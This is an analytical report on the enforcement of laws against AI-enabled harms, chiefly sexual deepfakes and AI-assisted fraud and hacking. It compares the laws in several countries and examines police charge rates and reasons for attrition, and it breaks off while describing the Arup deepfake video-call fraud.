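# Whether police, prosecutors and courts can enforce laws against AI-enabled harms

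## What do these laws forbid, and what does it take to enforce them?

Generative AI, software that produces images, sound or text on request, has made several old kinds of crime easier to commit. Many countries have laws that cover these crimes, and legislatures have quickly added more since 2023. But before anyone is punished, a victim has to report the harm, police have to find out who caused it, a prosecutor has to judge that the evidence will hold up, and a court has to convict. Cases drop out at every stage, a loss known as attrition.

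Most of the new legislation targets sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Nudification tools (apps, websites or models that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude) take almost no skill to use. *When justice fails* (UN News, 2026) cites a 2023 count in which 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and nearly all of them showed women. Intimate image abuse is the wider term for making, sharing or threatening to share sexual or nude images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Sexual images of children fall under separate, older laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some laws treat AI-generated CSAM differently depending on whether it depicts a real child.

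Another group of harms is fraud, in which the offender clones a voice or face to pose as a relative in trouble, a company director or a celebrity, and asks for money. The last group is harassment and stalking, in which offenders can use AI to target one person with large numbers of messages, fake profiles and humiliating pictures. The groups overlap, since a stalker may send sexual deepfakes and a blackmailer may threaten to send them.

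### The laws on sexual images

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the President signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a deepfake. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image was not a matter of public concern, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The Act covers a deepfake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. It does not cover a deepfake that its maker never publishes or threatens to publish.

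The same Act requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as Dupree, Hanlon and Laub (2026) explain in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*.

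England and Wales reached a broadly similar law by amendment, then extended it further. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* punished people who disclosed a private sexual photograph of someone with intent to cause that person distress. It did not cover pictures that became sexual only through editing, which excluded most deepfakes. In 2021 Parliament also made it an offence to threaten such disclosure, and the government's policy paper *Threats to disclose private sexual photographs and films* notes that the prosecution does not have to prove the image exists. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the offence from 31 January 2024. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* (2024) explains that the new offences cover images that show "or appear to show" a person, which includes deepfakes. The basic offence does not require intent to cause distress.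 It requires only that the victim did not consent and that the sharer did not reasonably believe they did.

Making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it private was legal until 6 February 2026, when the creation offence in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. The Act also makes it a crime to ask for such an image, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the person asked is. The offence can therefore cover a customer in Leeds who requests an image from a website run from another continent.

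The latest law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make or supply a nudification tool, although suppliers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A 48-hour takedown duty for platforms, overseen by the communications regulator Ofcom, started the same day. In August 2026 other parts of the Act still had no start date and so could not yet be enforced. They include the offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built to produce CSAM, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

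South Korea's law goes further and also covers people who view sexual deepfakes. Before 2024, CBS News reported, the crime was to create a sexual deepfake intending to distribute it, and the maximum sentence was five years. An amendment in autumn 2024 raised the maximum to seven years and removed the need to prove an intent to distribute. It also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such material. Late in the debate, lawmakers added the word "knowingly" to the possession and viewing clause because they were concerned about people who come across the material unknowingly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. After a court in Goyang acquitted a man over AI-generated nudes, ten lawmakers proposed in August 2026 to extend the law to images with no real victim, Jung (2026) wrote in The Korea Times.

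Australia's 2024 federal offence covers sending the material, and the maximum penalty is higher if the sender also made or altered it. Bailie (2026) lists the Australian penalties along with many others in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a comparison for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

| Jurisdiction | Law | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Take It Down Act 2025 | Publishing a real intimate image or a deepfake | 2 years; 3 if the victim is a minor |
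| | | Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months; 30 months if the victim is a minor |
| England and Wales | 2015 Act, as amended in 2021 (replaced in 2024) | Disclosing, or threatening to disclose, a private sexual image with intent to distress | 2 years |
| | Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent | 6 months |
| | | The same with intent to distress or for sexual gratification; threats to share | 2 years |
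| | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting a deepfake of an adult | 6 months |
| | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or supplying a nudification tool | 3 years |
| South Korea | 2024 amendment | Making or distributing a sexual deepfake | 7 years |
| | | Knowingly possessing, buying, storing or watching one | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | 2024 legislation | Transmitting a sexual deepfake | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made or altered it |

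Creating a sexual deepfake can be punished by up to seven years in prison in South Korea and six months in England. In the United States, federal law applies only if someone publishes the deepfake or threatens to. European Union members have until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. Fewer than half of all countries have laws that address online abuse, according to UN News.

### Older laws that already apply

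Prosecutors in England and Wales can mostly use existing laws against AI-generated CSAM. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs" that look like photographs of a child. A 2009 offence covers non-photographic images, which include computer-generated images, cartoons and drawings, according to Crown Prosecution Service guidance. In the US, the Take It Down Act likewise leaves such material to existing child exploitation law.

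Fraud needs even less adjustment. The Fraud Act 2006 in England and Wales punishes a dishonest false representation made for gain with up to ten years in prison, whether the liar used a forged letter or a cloned voice. The US wire fraud statute dates from 1952. For harassment and stalking, English police can similarly use the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, the blackmail offence of 1968 or the controlling behaviour offence of 2015. The *Online Safety Act* added two communications offences that cover AI-made messages without mentioning AI. One covers threats of death, rape, serious injury or serious financial loss (up to five years). The other covers messages that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause real psychological or physical harm (up to 51 weeks).

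A missing law is rarely the obstacle to enforcement for fraud, stalking and much CSAM. It was the obstacle for sexual deepfakes of adults until very recently, and some of the relevant offences are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

### From a report to a sentence

A criminal case normally begins with a report, usually from the victim to local police. Some cases, especially those involving CSAM, begin with a report from a platform or a hotline. Police then decide whether to record the report as a crime. An officer who does not recognise a deepfake as an offence may give the victim advice and send them home.

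Next, investigators need to link the account to a suspect. They ask the platform for registration details and connection records, then ask an internet provider whose connection it was. If either company is abroad, the request may have to go through another government. Once police have a name, they can seize phones and computers and pass them to digital forensics specialists, who recover and interpret evidence from devices and online accounts. The victim's own phone often holds evidence too. The College of Policing tells officers to gather this evidence quickly, with the victim's consent and as little intrusion into their life as possible. It also tells them to collect messages that show targeting or purpose, since several of the offences depend on what the sender wanted.

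The file then goes to a prosecutor. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service decides on charges in all but the more minor cases. It asks whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. In the United States, local or state prosecutors handle most criminal cases, but federal prosecutors bring charges under the Take It Down Act, typically after the Federal Bureau of Investigation has investigated.

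Small procedural rules, such as time limits, can end a case at this point. Magistrates' courts in England and Wales, which handle the less serious offences, ordinarily cannot try a case unless proceedings begin within six months of the offence. Parliament extended this limit to three years for the offences of creating or requesting a deepfake, provided that proceedings begin within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does the same for the basic sharing offence, but that part of the Act was not yet in force in July 2026. Until it is, if a woman finds the image seven months after an ex-partner shared it, it will usually be too late to charge him with the basic offence, which is the simplest to prove because it doesn't require proof of motive. The more serious versions have no such time limit, but the prosecutor has to prove why he shared the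 image.

If the defendant pleads guilty or the court convicts them, the judge or magistrates pass sentence, but this does not by itself remove the images. Courts can take away the devices that hold them, and the Crown Prosecution Service has updated its guidance to remind prosecutors to ask for this. The 2026 Act adds an order requiring the offender to delete the images and take them offline, but this was also not in force by August 2026.

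Local police do most of this work. National bodies, such as Britain's National Crime Agency, take on organised, cross-border or technically difficult cases. Regulators such as Ofcom and the FTC are outside the criminal process and deal mainly with companies. A victim can't get her harasser punished directly through them, though she may get the picture removed.

### Two standards of proof

A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. English judges tell juries they must be sure the defendant is guilty. In a civil case, such as a claim for damages, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

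The gap between the civil and criminal standards of proof matters a great deal for crimes committed by computer. Suppose a deepfake came from a laptop that two flatmates share, and the surrounding messages make it about 70 per cent likely that a particular one of them made it. A civil court could find against that flatmate, but a criminal court should acquit. Takedown cases avoid this problem because nobody has to prove who posted an image to show that a platform failed to remove it within 48 hours.

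Some of the newer offences shift part of the burden of proof to the defendant. In England, a person accused of creating a deepfake who claims a "reasonable excuse" has to prove it. But the prosecution must still prove that the defendant, and not someone else such as a flatmate, created the image.

### How to read an enforcement figure

Published figures on enforcement differ mostly in their denominators. Suppose 1,000 people suffer intimate image abuse in a year and 200 of them go to the police, who record 160 offences. Police find a suspect in 64 of those. Sixteen lead to a charge, and 12 to a conviction.

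In one police force in one year, the charge rate (offences that led to a charge or court summons, divided by offences the police recorded) is 10 per cent. The clearance rate is higher, at 40 per cent, because it includes every case in which police found a suspect, whether or not anyone was then charged or convicted. The conviction rate at court is 75 per cent, and 1.2 per cent of victims saw someone convicted. A country reporting 40 per cent clearance may therefore be doing no better than one reporting a 10 per cent charge rate.

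Only the last of these figures includes unreported harm, and in real life nobody knows the 1,000, though surveys can estimate it roughly. There are good reasons to think much harm goes unreported. UN News describes police and lawyers repeatedly asking survivors to view and describe the abusive material, and asking questions such as whether they are sure the image is not real. Better treatment of victims would bring in more reports, many of them hard to solve, so the charge rate could fall even as the service improved.

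Timing also distorts charge rates. Police may record an offence in November and charge someone the following summer, so the rate for the most recent year tends to look lower than it will eventually be. Some tables count offences and others count people, so a man with fifty victims can add fifty offences to one table and one person to another.

Trends over time need the same care. Jung reports 31 deepfake sex crimes in South Korea in 2020 and 550 in 2024. Much of that rise is surely real, but the offence only took effect in mid-2020, and by late 2024 the law covered more conduct and the public had heard far more about it.

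South Korea can at least count deepfake cases, because it has a separate offence for them. The English sharing offence covers real and fake images in the same words, so the number of charges under it does not show how many involved AI. Fraud statistics have the same limitation, because the charge does not depend on whether the caller cloned a voice or imitated one. Most of the available enforcement statistics combine cases with and without AI in this way, so they are evidence about AI-made material only to the extent that police and courts handle it like other material.

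## How often does a report of intimate image abuse lead to a charge?

In England and Wales, about one recorded offence in twenty leads to a charge. The most detailed evidence comes from Refuge, a domestic abuse charity that sent freedom of information requests to all 43 police forces and got usable outcome data from 25. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* (Fflur Jones, 2026) found that these forces recorded 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026, of which 1,047 (4.8%) led to a charge or a summons to court. In more than half of all cases, police had identified a suspect but charged nobody.

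| Outcome | Offences | Share of recorded offences |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect identified, but the victim withdrew or could not support the case | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Suspect identified and victim supportive, but problems with evidence | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Everything else | 8,593 | 39.2% |
| All recorded offences | 21,905 | 100% |

Failure to find a suspect is not the main reason that cases drop out. Police had a suspect in 13,312 cases (the first three rows), and only 7.9% of those ended in a charge. If police had also found a suspect in the other 8,593 cases, and those cases had led to a charge equally often, the overall charge rate would have risen from 4.8% to 7.9%.

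Refuge did not break down the "everything else" row, but West Midlands Police, which is missing from Refuge's totals, has published a full set of outcomes. The force recorded 3,084 of these offences between July 2022 and February 2026. It closed 529 (17%) because it found no suspect, and another 256 (8%) because it had no named suspect and the victim did not support further action. It brought charges in 66 cases (2.1%) and used a caution or a community resolution, an informal settlement that can be as little as an apology, in 70.

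The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a charge rate of 5.0% for residential burglary, almost the same as Refuge's figure for intimate image abuse. But police closed 72% of those burglaries without identifying a suspect, whereas most intimate image abuse cases fail even though police usually have a suspect's name.

### More reports, but no more charges

The 25 forces recorded 4,058 offences in the year ending June 2022 and 5,151 in the year ending June 2025. Charges went from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

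Changes in recording may account for some of the fall in the charge rate. Nearly all of the growth in recorded offences came in the last of those years, after the Online Safety Act offences had taken effect. Before January 2024, forces did not have to record threats to share intimate images as a separate offence, and many did so inconsistently. If the newly recorded threats were weaker cases, they would have lowered the charge rate. Data from the eight forces that could distinguish threats from other offences show little sign of this. In the year to June 2025, 5.1% of threats led to a charge, slightly more than for intimate image offences as a whole.

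National figures also suggest that charges have barely grown. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) press release *'Revenge porn' victims are often stalked and harassed by ex-partners* reports 578 charged offences, in 445 cases, between June 2021 and June 2022. The Home Office counted 569 charges in 2025/26, according to #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*, a formal complaint about failings across police forces that campaigners submitted in October 2026. The CPS and the Home Office count charges differently, which could hide a small rise or fall but not a large rise.

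The number of reports will probably keep growing. The National Police Chiefs' Council expects more people to come forward after the criminalisation of deepfake creation (*New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*). NCVPP's national police assessment, *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), lists image-based abuse among five critical threats. If reports increase and forces don't charge more people, the charge rate will fall further.

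### Missing forces and open cases

Refuge's total leaves out 18 forces, including the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London. This probably makes the charge rate look slightly too high. An earlier round of Refuge's research included the Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police. Bottomley and Bruckmayer, in *Intimate image abuse*, counted 534 charges for 13,860 offences recorded between January 2019 and July 2022, a rate of 3.9%. The Metropolitan Police had charged 87 of its 3,356 offences and West Midlands Police 28 of its 1,800. Without those two forces, the rate would have been 4.8%, the same as in the later study.

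The super-complaint from #NotYourPorn and its partners covers more forces and reports a similar result. It found a charge rate of 4.5% across 39 forces in 2025, with some forces below 1%. These are campaigners' figures, as Refuge's are, but the underlying counts come from the police.

A more serious objection is that some cases are still open, because sexual offences take a long time to investigate. Of the sexual offences that police recorded in the year ending March 2025, 4.2% had led to a charge when the Home Office first published the figures, and 7.4% had a year later. Refuge's figures for late 2025 and early 2026 will surely rise in the same way.

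The charge rates for earlier years could rise much less. West Midlands Police recorded 904 offences in the year ending June 2025. By the time it answered the request in 2026, 20 had led to a charge and only ten were still open. Even if all ten led to a charge, the rate would rise from 2.2% to 3.3%.

Counts also depend on how a force searches its records. Mason (2025), in *Five revenge porn offences over six years in Cambridgeshire end in charge*, reported that Cambridgeshire Police had recorded 69 incidents between January 2019 and October 2024. Refuge's first request to the same force had returned 306 offences for a period little more than half as long. The charge rate was about 7% in both sources, but dividing the charges from one by the offences from the other would produce a meaningless figure.

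Cases are even harder to follow through to conviction. When someone asked the ONS, the national statistics office, how many of these offences led to a charge or conviction, it referred them to the CPS. The CPS does not record a charge rate for the offence. Its staff had to go through individual case files to answer a question about convictions in West Yorkshire, according to the CPS's *'Revenge porn' prosecutions and outcomes for West Yorkshire police 2021 to 2024*. They found 47 convictions between January 2021 and June 2024, 36 of them with a custodial sentence. The CPS had already destroyed another 27 files under its retention policy.

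### Why Cheshire charges more often than Dyfed-Powys

Charge rates in Refuge's 2026 data range from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys, a rural Welsh force, to 10.4% in Cheshire. The Dyfed-Powys figure is based on one charge for 112 offences. At the average rate, a force with that many offences would make about five charges and have roughly a 3% chance of making one or none. With 25 forces in the comparison, one such result is not very surprising.

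Cheshire made 94 charges, when the average rate would have produced about 43, and chance can't explain that difference. Norfolk, with 78 charges for 929 offences (8.4%), is also well above what chance would produce, though a few offenders with many victims each could inflate either force's figure. At the low end, Devon and Cornwall charged only 3.0% of 1,384 offences, and Greater Manchester 3.6% of 2,917.

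Fflur Jones attributes the variation to inconsistent practice and wants police to study what the better forces do. That is worth trying, but the figures don't establish that Cheshire investigates better. Forces differ in how readily they record an offence, and a force that records many weak allegations will have a lower charge rate than one that turns them away. Eight of the forces, including Cheshire, explicitly counted threats, and others may not have.

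The ranking of police forces also changed a lot between Refuge's two studies. Bedfordshire had the highest charge rate in the first, at 11%, but was close to average in the second, at 5.1%. North Yorkshire fell from 9% to 3.6%, while Cheshire rose from 6% to 10.4%. These changes suggest that stable differences in skill or resources don't explain most of the spread between forces, particularly since the two studies overlap by a year.

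Cheshire's charge rate was the highest of any force. If all 25 forces had matched it, they would have made about 2,270 charges instead of 1,047, but nine in ten recorded offences would still not have led to a charge.

### Why victims withdraw

Victims withdrew, or felt unable to support the case, in 31% of the offences in Refuge's data. Home Office figures for sexual offences in general are similar: police closed 32% of them in the year ending March 2026 because the victim did not support further action. In the previous year, the equivalent figure was 58% for violence linked to domestic abuse and 37% for other violence. Victims often have reasons not to pursue a partner or former partner through the courts. Refuge says intimate image abuse frequently happens in such relationships, so many victims would probably withdraw even if policing were excellent.

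It is harder to establish how often victims withdraw because of bad policing. Refuge's support workers describe women who dropped out after officers said they should not have shared the images, or told them to come back once the offender had carried out his threat. Others feared retaliation or did not want a series of officers looking at the pictures. These accounts come from women who went to a charity for help, and Refuge calls some of the evidence anecdotal.

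*Image-based sexual abuse* (Huber, 2025) reports similar findings from a criminologist's interviews with 17 women who had been victims, six lawyers and support workers, four police officers and a prosecutor. Eleven of the women had gone to the police, and only three felt that officers had treated them with respect. One of those three was a friend of the officer. Another thought she had been lucky because her case involved blackmail, which brought in senior investigators. Six women complained that police failed to keep them informed, and one had to keep ringing for updates.

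Huber did the fieldwork in 2016 and 2017, and asked the Revenge Porn Helpline, a support service, to focus on finding women who had contacted the police. So the interviews can't show how common these experiences are, or whether police have improved since. Victims then had no automatic right to anonymity, and a support worker told Huber that this put people off going to court. Victims of the offences introduced in 2024 do have that right, because those offences are sexual offences in law.

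Much of the dissatisfaction seems to remain. In a more recent survey for the super-complaint, 48% of people who had reported image-based abuse to the police said they would not do so again. People with bad experiences are more likely to answer a campaign group's survey, so the percentage for all victims may well be lower.

Some victims may want something other than a prosecution. One woman told Huber that the police were more interested in arresting the man than in helping her get rid of the images. In the #NotYourPorn survey, only 15% of those who had gone to the police said officers took steps to remove the material. Police use the same outcome code, which counts as a withdrawal in the statistics, for a woman who stops answering the detective's calls after a helpline gets her pictures taken down and for a woman whose ex-partner frightened her into silence.

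### Why the evidence falls short

In a further 25% of Refuge's cases, police had a suspect and a willing victim but not enough evidence to proceed. In a few of these, police had identified the suspect but could not find them. In most, investigators presumably could not prove that the suspect shared the image, or could not prove something else the law required.

Refuge's support workers blame much of this on the way police collect evidence. Victims often don't have a copy of the image, because the offender sent it to other people or only threatened to send it, so the best evidence is on the offender's phone. Yet some officers took the victim's phone but not the suspect's, or invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to delete the evidence. Almost 80% of the 23 detailed case studies in the super-complaint involved problems with evidence. Some victims had to ask friends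 or relatives to download and screenshot the images because police had not done so.

Arrests are uncommon. In the first year of the new offences, West Midlands Police recorded 744 of them with adult victims and made 115 arrests. When it published the figures, it had charged six and was still investigating 78. The force points out that a suspect who comes in voluntarily can still end up in court, but an officer who makes an arrest can usually search the suspect and seize his phone on the spot.

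Officers also sometimes misunderstood the law. A support worker told Huber about a man who printed intimate pictures of his girlfriend and put them under every car in the street by her gym. Police said this was not "revenge pornography", although the offence had never been limited to the internet. Officers told other women that the offence only covered images shared on social media, or only applied to ex-partners. Police from small forces told Huber they had time to investigate thoroughly and stay with a victim through to court, but they suspected that larger forces did not.

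The law was also an obstacle until 2024, because prosecutors had to prove that the offender meant to cause distress. In one of Huber's examples, a man emailed a woman's picture to all her colleagues, and police still doubted that they could show intent. A police officer described the old offence as "intent or nothing". If proving this was the main difficulty, charges should have become more common once the basic sharing offence no longer required proof of intent to cause distress.

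The charge rate has not risen so far under the new law in the West Midlands, the only force here with figures detailed enough to check. The force charged 27 of 1,117 offences under the old law (2.4%) and 39 of 1,967 under the new one (2.0%), although 115 of the newer cases were still open. Problems with evidence ended about a fifth of cases under each law.

Part of the explanation may be that officers rarely use the basic offence. They recorded only 199 of those 1,967 crimes under it, and classed the rest as threats or as sharing for a particular motive. The basic offence led to a charge in eight of 199 cases (4%), compared with 26 of 1,254 (2%) for sharing with a motive. This difference is consistent with motive being hard to prove, but with only eight charges it could easily be due to chance.

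### What the figures can reveal about deepfakes

None of these charge rates separates real images from AI-made ones. When a member of Parliament asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes police had recorded in each of the last three years, Sarah Jones (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, replied for the Home Office that the information "is not centrally held". Refuge's 4.8% covers whatever images people reported, and most were probably real photographs and videos over most of the period.

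The charge rate for deepfakes may well be different. An offender has to obtain a real intimate image before sharing it, which often points to a partner or former partner. Anyone who can find an ordinary photo of a woman online can make a deepfake of her, so more of the suspects will be strangers and police will more often start without a name. But a deepfake that a boy passes round his own school may be no harder to trace than a real photograph. Neither Refuge nor the Home Office has data showing which kind of case is more common.

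There is even less evidence on the offences of creating a deepfake or asking someone else to make one, which took effect in February 2026. The request to West Midlands Police covered both, and the force had recorded neither by the end of that month. The offences were only about three weeks old by then, so that result means very little. Even over time, recorded creation offences may be a poor measure of how often people make deepfakes. If someone makes one and keeps it on his own laptop, the victim doesn't know about it, so police are most likely to find the image while searching the device for some other reason.

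### Australia and the United States

A 19-year-old man is the first person reported to have been prosecuted under Australia's 2024 deepfake law. Arise News' *First Prosecution Of its Kind As Teen Faces Charges* reports that he faced 20 federal charges and pleaded guilty to four offences. Prosecutors then withdrew some of the other counts. The case shows that the law can produce a conviction, but not how many reports never lead to a charge.

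Australian research gives some idea of why cases fail there. In a 2018 study that Huber summarises, Henry, Flynn and Powell found that police struggled to identify offenders, obtain evidence, work across jurisdictions and get service providers to cooperate. The study predates the federal deepfake offence and gives no charge rate to compare with the English one.

State deepfake laws in the United States don't all define the offence the same way, so a charge rate has to be calculated for each state, using the number of prosecutions and the number of reports police received. Press releases aren't enough, because prosecutors announce the cases they bring and not the ones police close. South Korea's police publish clearance figures, but these can't be used as charge rates, because police can have a suspect without bringing a charge. In Refuge's data, police had a suspect in at least 61% of cases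 and brought a charge in 4.8%.

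## How often are AI-enabled fraud and hacking prosecuted?

Fraud and hacking lead to a charge much less often than intimate image abuse does. In the year to March 2025, 1,225,778 frauds and 55,576 offences of computer misuse, the legal category that covers hacking, were recorded in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Police closed 5,530 fraud offences and 61 computer misuse offences with a charge or summons that year, about one for every 220 recorded frauds and one for every 910 recorded computer misuse offences. The charge rate for other crimes with a victim was 6.3%, or about one in 16.

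These are the latest official figures. The Home Office left fraud and computer misuse out of its July 2026 release because Report Fraud had just replaced Action Fraud as the national reporting service. None of the figures separates cases that involved AI from cases that did not.

The result depends heavily on the denominator. The survey estimates in the first row come from the Office for National Statistics, which asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them.

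| Denominator, year to March 2025 | Fraud | Charges as a share | Computer misuse | Charges as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents estimated from the survey | 4.2 million | 0.13% | 692,000 | 0.01% |
| Recorded offences | 1,225,778 | 0.45% | 55,576 | 0.11% |
| Offences sent to a police force | 50,715 | 10.9% | 2,202 | 2.8% |
| Offences that police forces closed | 42,847 | 12.9% | 4,667 | 1.3% |

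Only the last row compares charges with the cases they came from. The Home Office can't yet link a recorded fraud to its outcome, so the charges in one year may be for offences from earlier years. In the year to March 2024, forces closed 41,612 fraud cases but received only 24,870 new ones.

The charge figures are also probably too low. The Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data, and other agencies that sometimes lead fraud investigations don't have to report their results. Even if the true number of fraud charges were twice the reported figure, it would still be under 1% of recorded offences.

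### Most frauds never reach a detective

Most fraud cases end before any local officer looks at them, whereas in intimate image abuse police usually have a suspect and the case fails later. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, part of the City of London Police, reviews fraud reports and sends a case to a police force only if it sees a viable lead. In the year to March 2025 it sent about 4% of recorded frauds and 4% of computer misuse offences. The Home Office explains that fraudsters often work in gangs, anonymously and from abroad, and leave little physical evidence such as CCTV footage.

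Of the fraud cases that police forces received and closed, about 13% ended in a charge, compared with the 4.8% that Refuge found for intimate image abuse. The bureau removes the hopeless cases before forces receive them, so the higher rate doesn't mean that police are better at investigating fraud. In 30% of the closed fraud cases, police had a suspect and a victim willing to cooperate but not enough evidence. In another 29%, they found no suspect.

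Hacking is harder to prosecute, even after this screening. Police found no suspect in 68% of the computer misuse cases they closed. Charges for computer misuse fell from 147 to 61 in a year, while recorded offences rose by 36%.

Fraud charges, by contrast, rose 49%, from 3,699 to 5,530. The number of frauds sent to forces doubled, but this may not reflect a big change in policy, because nearly all of the increase went to the Metropolitan Police and included one very large case. Other forces together received only 14% more. The bureau has also changed how it selects cases, and some forces say they closed more cases because they received more. It will take another year or two of data to see whether the rise in charges continues, especially since specialist staffing has grown much more slowly than the number of offences (Knowles, 2026, *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*).

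### The American estimate of 0.3%

The United States has no equivalent official rate. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* cites a US Sentencing Commission report as the most current government analysis. According to that report, federal courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, or about 320 a year. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 298,728 complaints in 2016.

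Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly 0.1%, but the two numbers don't cover the same crimes. The sentencing count presumably includes people who sold drugs on the dark web, and it leaves out ordinary email fraud and all cases handled by state courts.

A more widely repeated estimate, that about 0.3% of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest, has similar problems. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, which Eoyang, Peters and colleagues wrote for the think tank Third Way in 2018. For 2016, state and local police had reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service had reported 251 arrests. The FBI had stopped publishing its figure, so they assumed that it made about as many arrests as in earlier years (105 in 2014 and 49 in 2015). They put the total at 871 to 927 and divided it by the 298,728 complaints to IC3. The parts add up to between 881 and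 937, but the difference hardly affects the result.

The estimate falls to 0.05% when it includes unreported crimes, assuming that only about one victim in six goes to the authorities.

The main weakness of the estimate is that it compares arrests mostly for hacking with complaints about every kind of online crime, including goods that never arrived. People arrested for online sale fraud were probably missing from the arrest count, even though their victims were included in the complaints. The arrest data also came from only 6,849 state and local agencies. Both problems make the estimate too low. However, not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed using IC3 complaints.

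The estimate also compares people arrested with incidents, and one offender can be responsible for many incidents, so three arrests per 1,000 incidents does not mean that an offender has a 0.3% chance of arrest. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a raid on a call centre in Noida, India, where police arrested six people for defrauding more than 600 Americans, or about one arrest for every 100 victims. If every online offender had 100 victims, three arrests per 1,000 incidents would mean that police had caught three offenders in ten. The real share must be far lower, since the FBI chose this case as a success story and the network may well have had more than six members.

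Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* acknowledges that the data behind the estimate are incomplete. But Third Way's *2020 Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* restated the estimate as three arrests per 1,000 incidents that occur, when the original calculation gave three per 1,000 that victims reported. The figure is now a decade old and was always rough, so it is best read as evidence that arrests were rare. The English data support the same conclusion for more recent years.

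Counting criminal charges can also overstate enforcement. American prosecutors often indict hackers they can't arrest, such as Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged administrator of the ransomware group LockBit, who is believed to be in Russia. TechTarget found that recent convictions have mostly involved affiliates and mid-level members of such groups. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026, after Georgia extradited him to the United States.

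### When does the FBI call a complaint AI-related?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Its annual report counted AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the offender used AI. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels of this kind, which the FBI uses only for tracking.

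The figure could include cases that didn't involve AI and miss cases that did. Someone who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme could be counted even if the fraudster never used AI. A grandmother who sent money after hearing a cloned voice would not be counted if she still believes the caller was a person imitating that voice.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. Reported losses are much smaller for the frauds that people most associate with deepfakes. Businesses reported $30 million in losses to AI-related email and payment fraud, which includes fake messages from a chief executive. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

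The FBI reports that total investment fraud losses were over $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI doesn't show it. The same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI, or if they used it only to write messages and it made little difference to whether victims paid.

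The report doesn't give the number of arrests or charges that resulted from the 22,364 complaints. The label is new, so there are no figures from earlier years to compare with.

Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023. They had received three cases by the end of May 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the legislature. A Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) paper reports none among the 11,565 technology crimes that police recorded in the first five months of 2026. Hong Kong's smaller size can't explain the gap between zero and the thousands of cases counted in the United States. A more likely explanation is that Hong Kong's police count a case only when they have reason to think a deepfake was used to deceive the victim, while the FBI counts any mention of AI.

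### The Arup fraud

One of Hong Kong's first three cases is probably the world's best-known deepfake fraud. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting the employee to a video meeting about confidential transactions. Dezeen reported that the employee was suspicious at first but felt reassured on seeing people who looked and sounded like colleagues.

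Police believe the fraudsters prerecorded the meeting, using video clips and recordings of the executive's voice that were publicly available online. The fake finance chief gave instructions but held no real conversation, and the fraudsters then ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, they also contacted staff by email, WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls.

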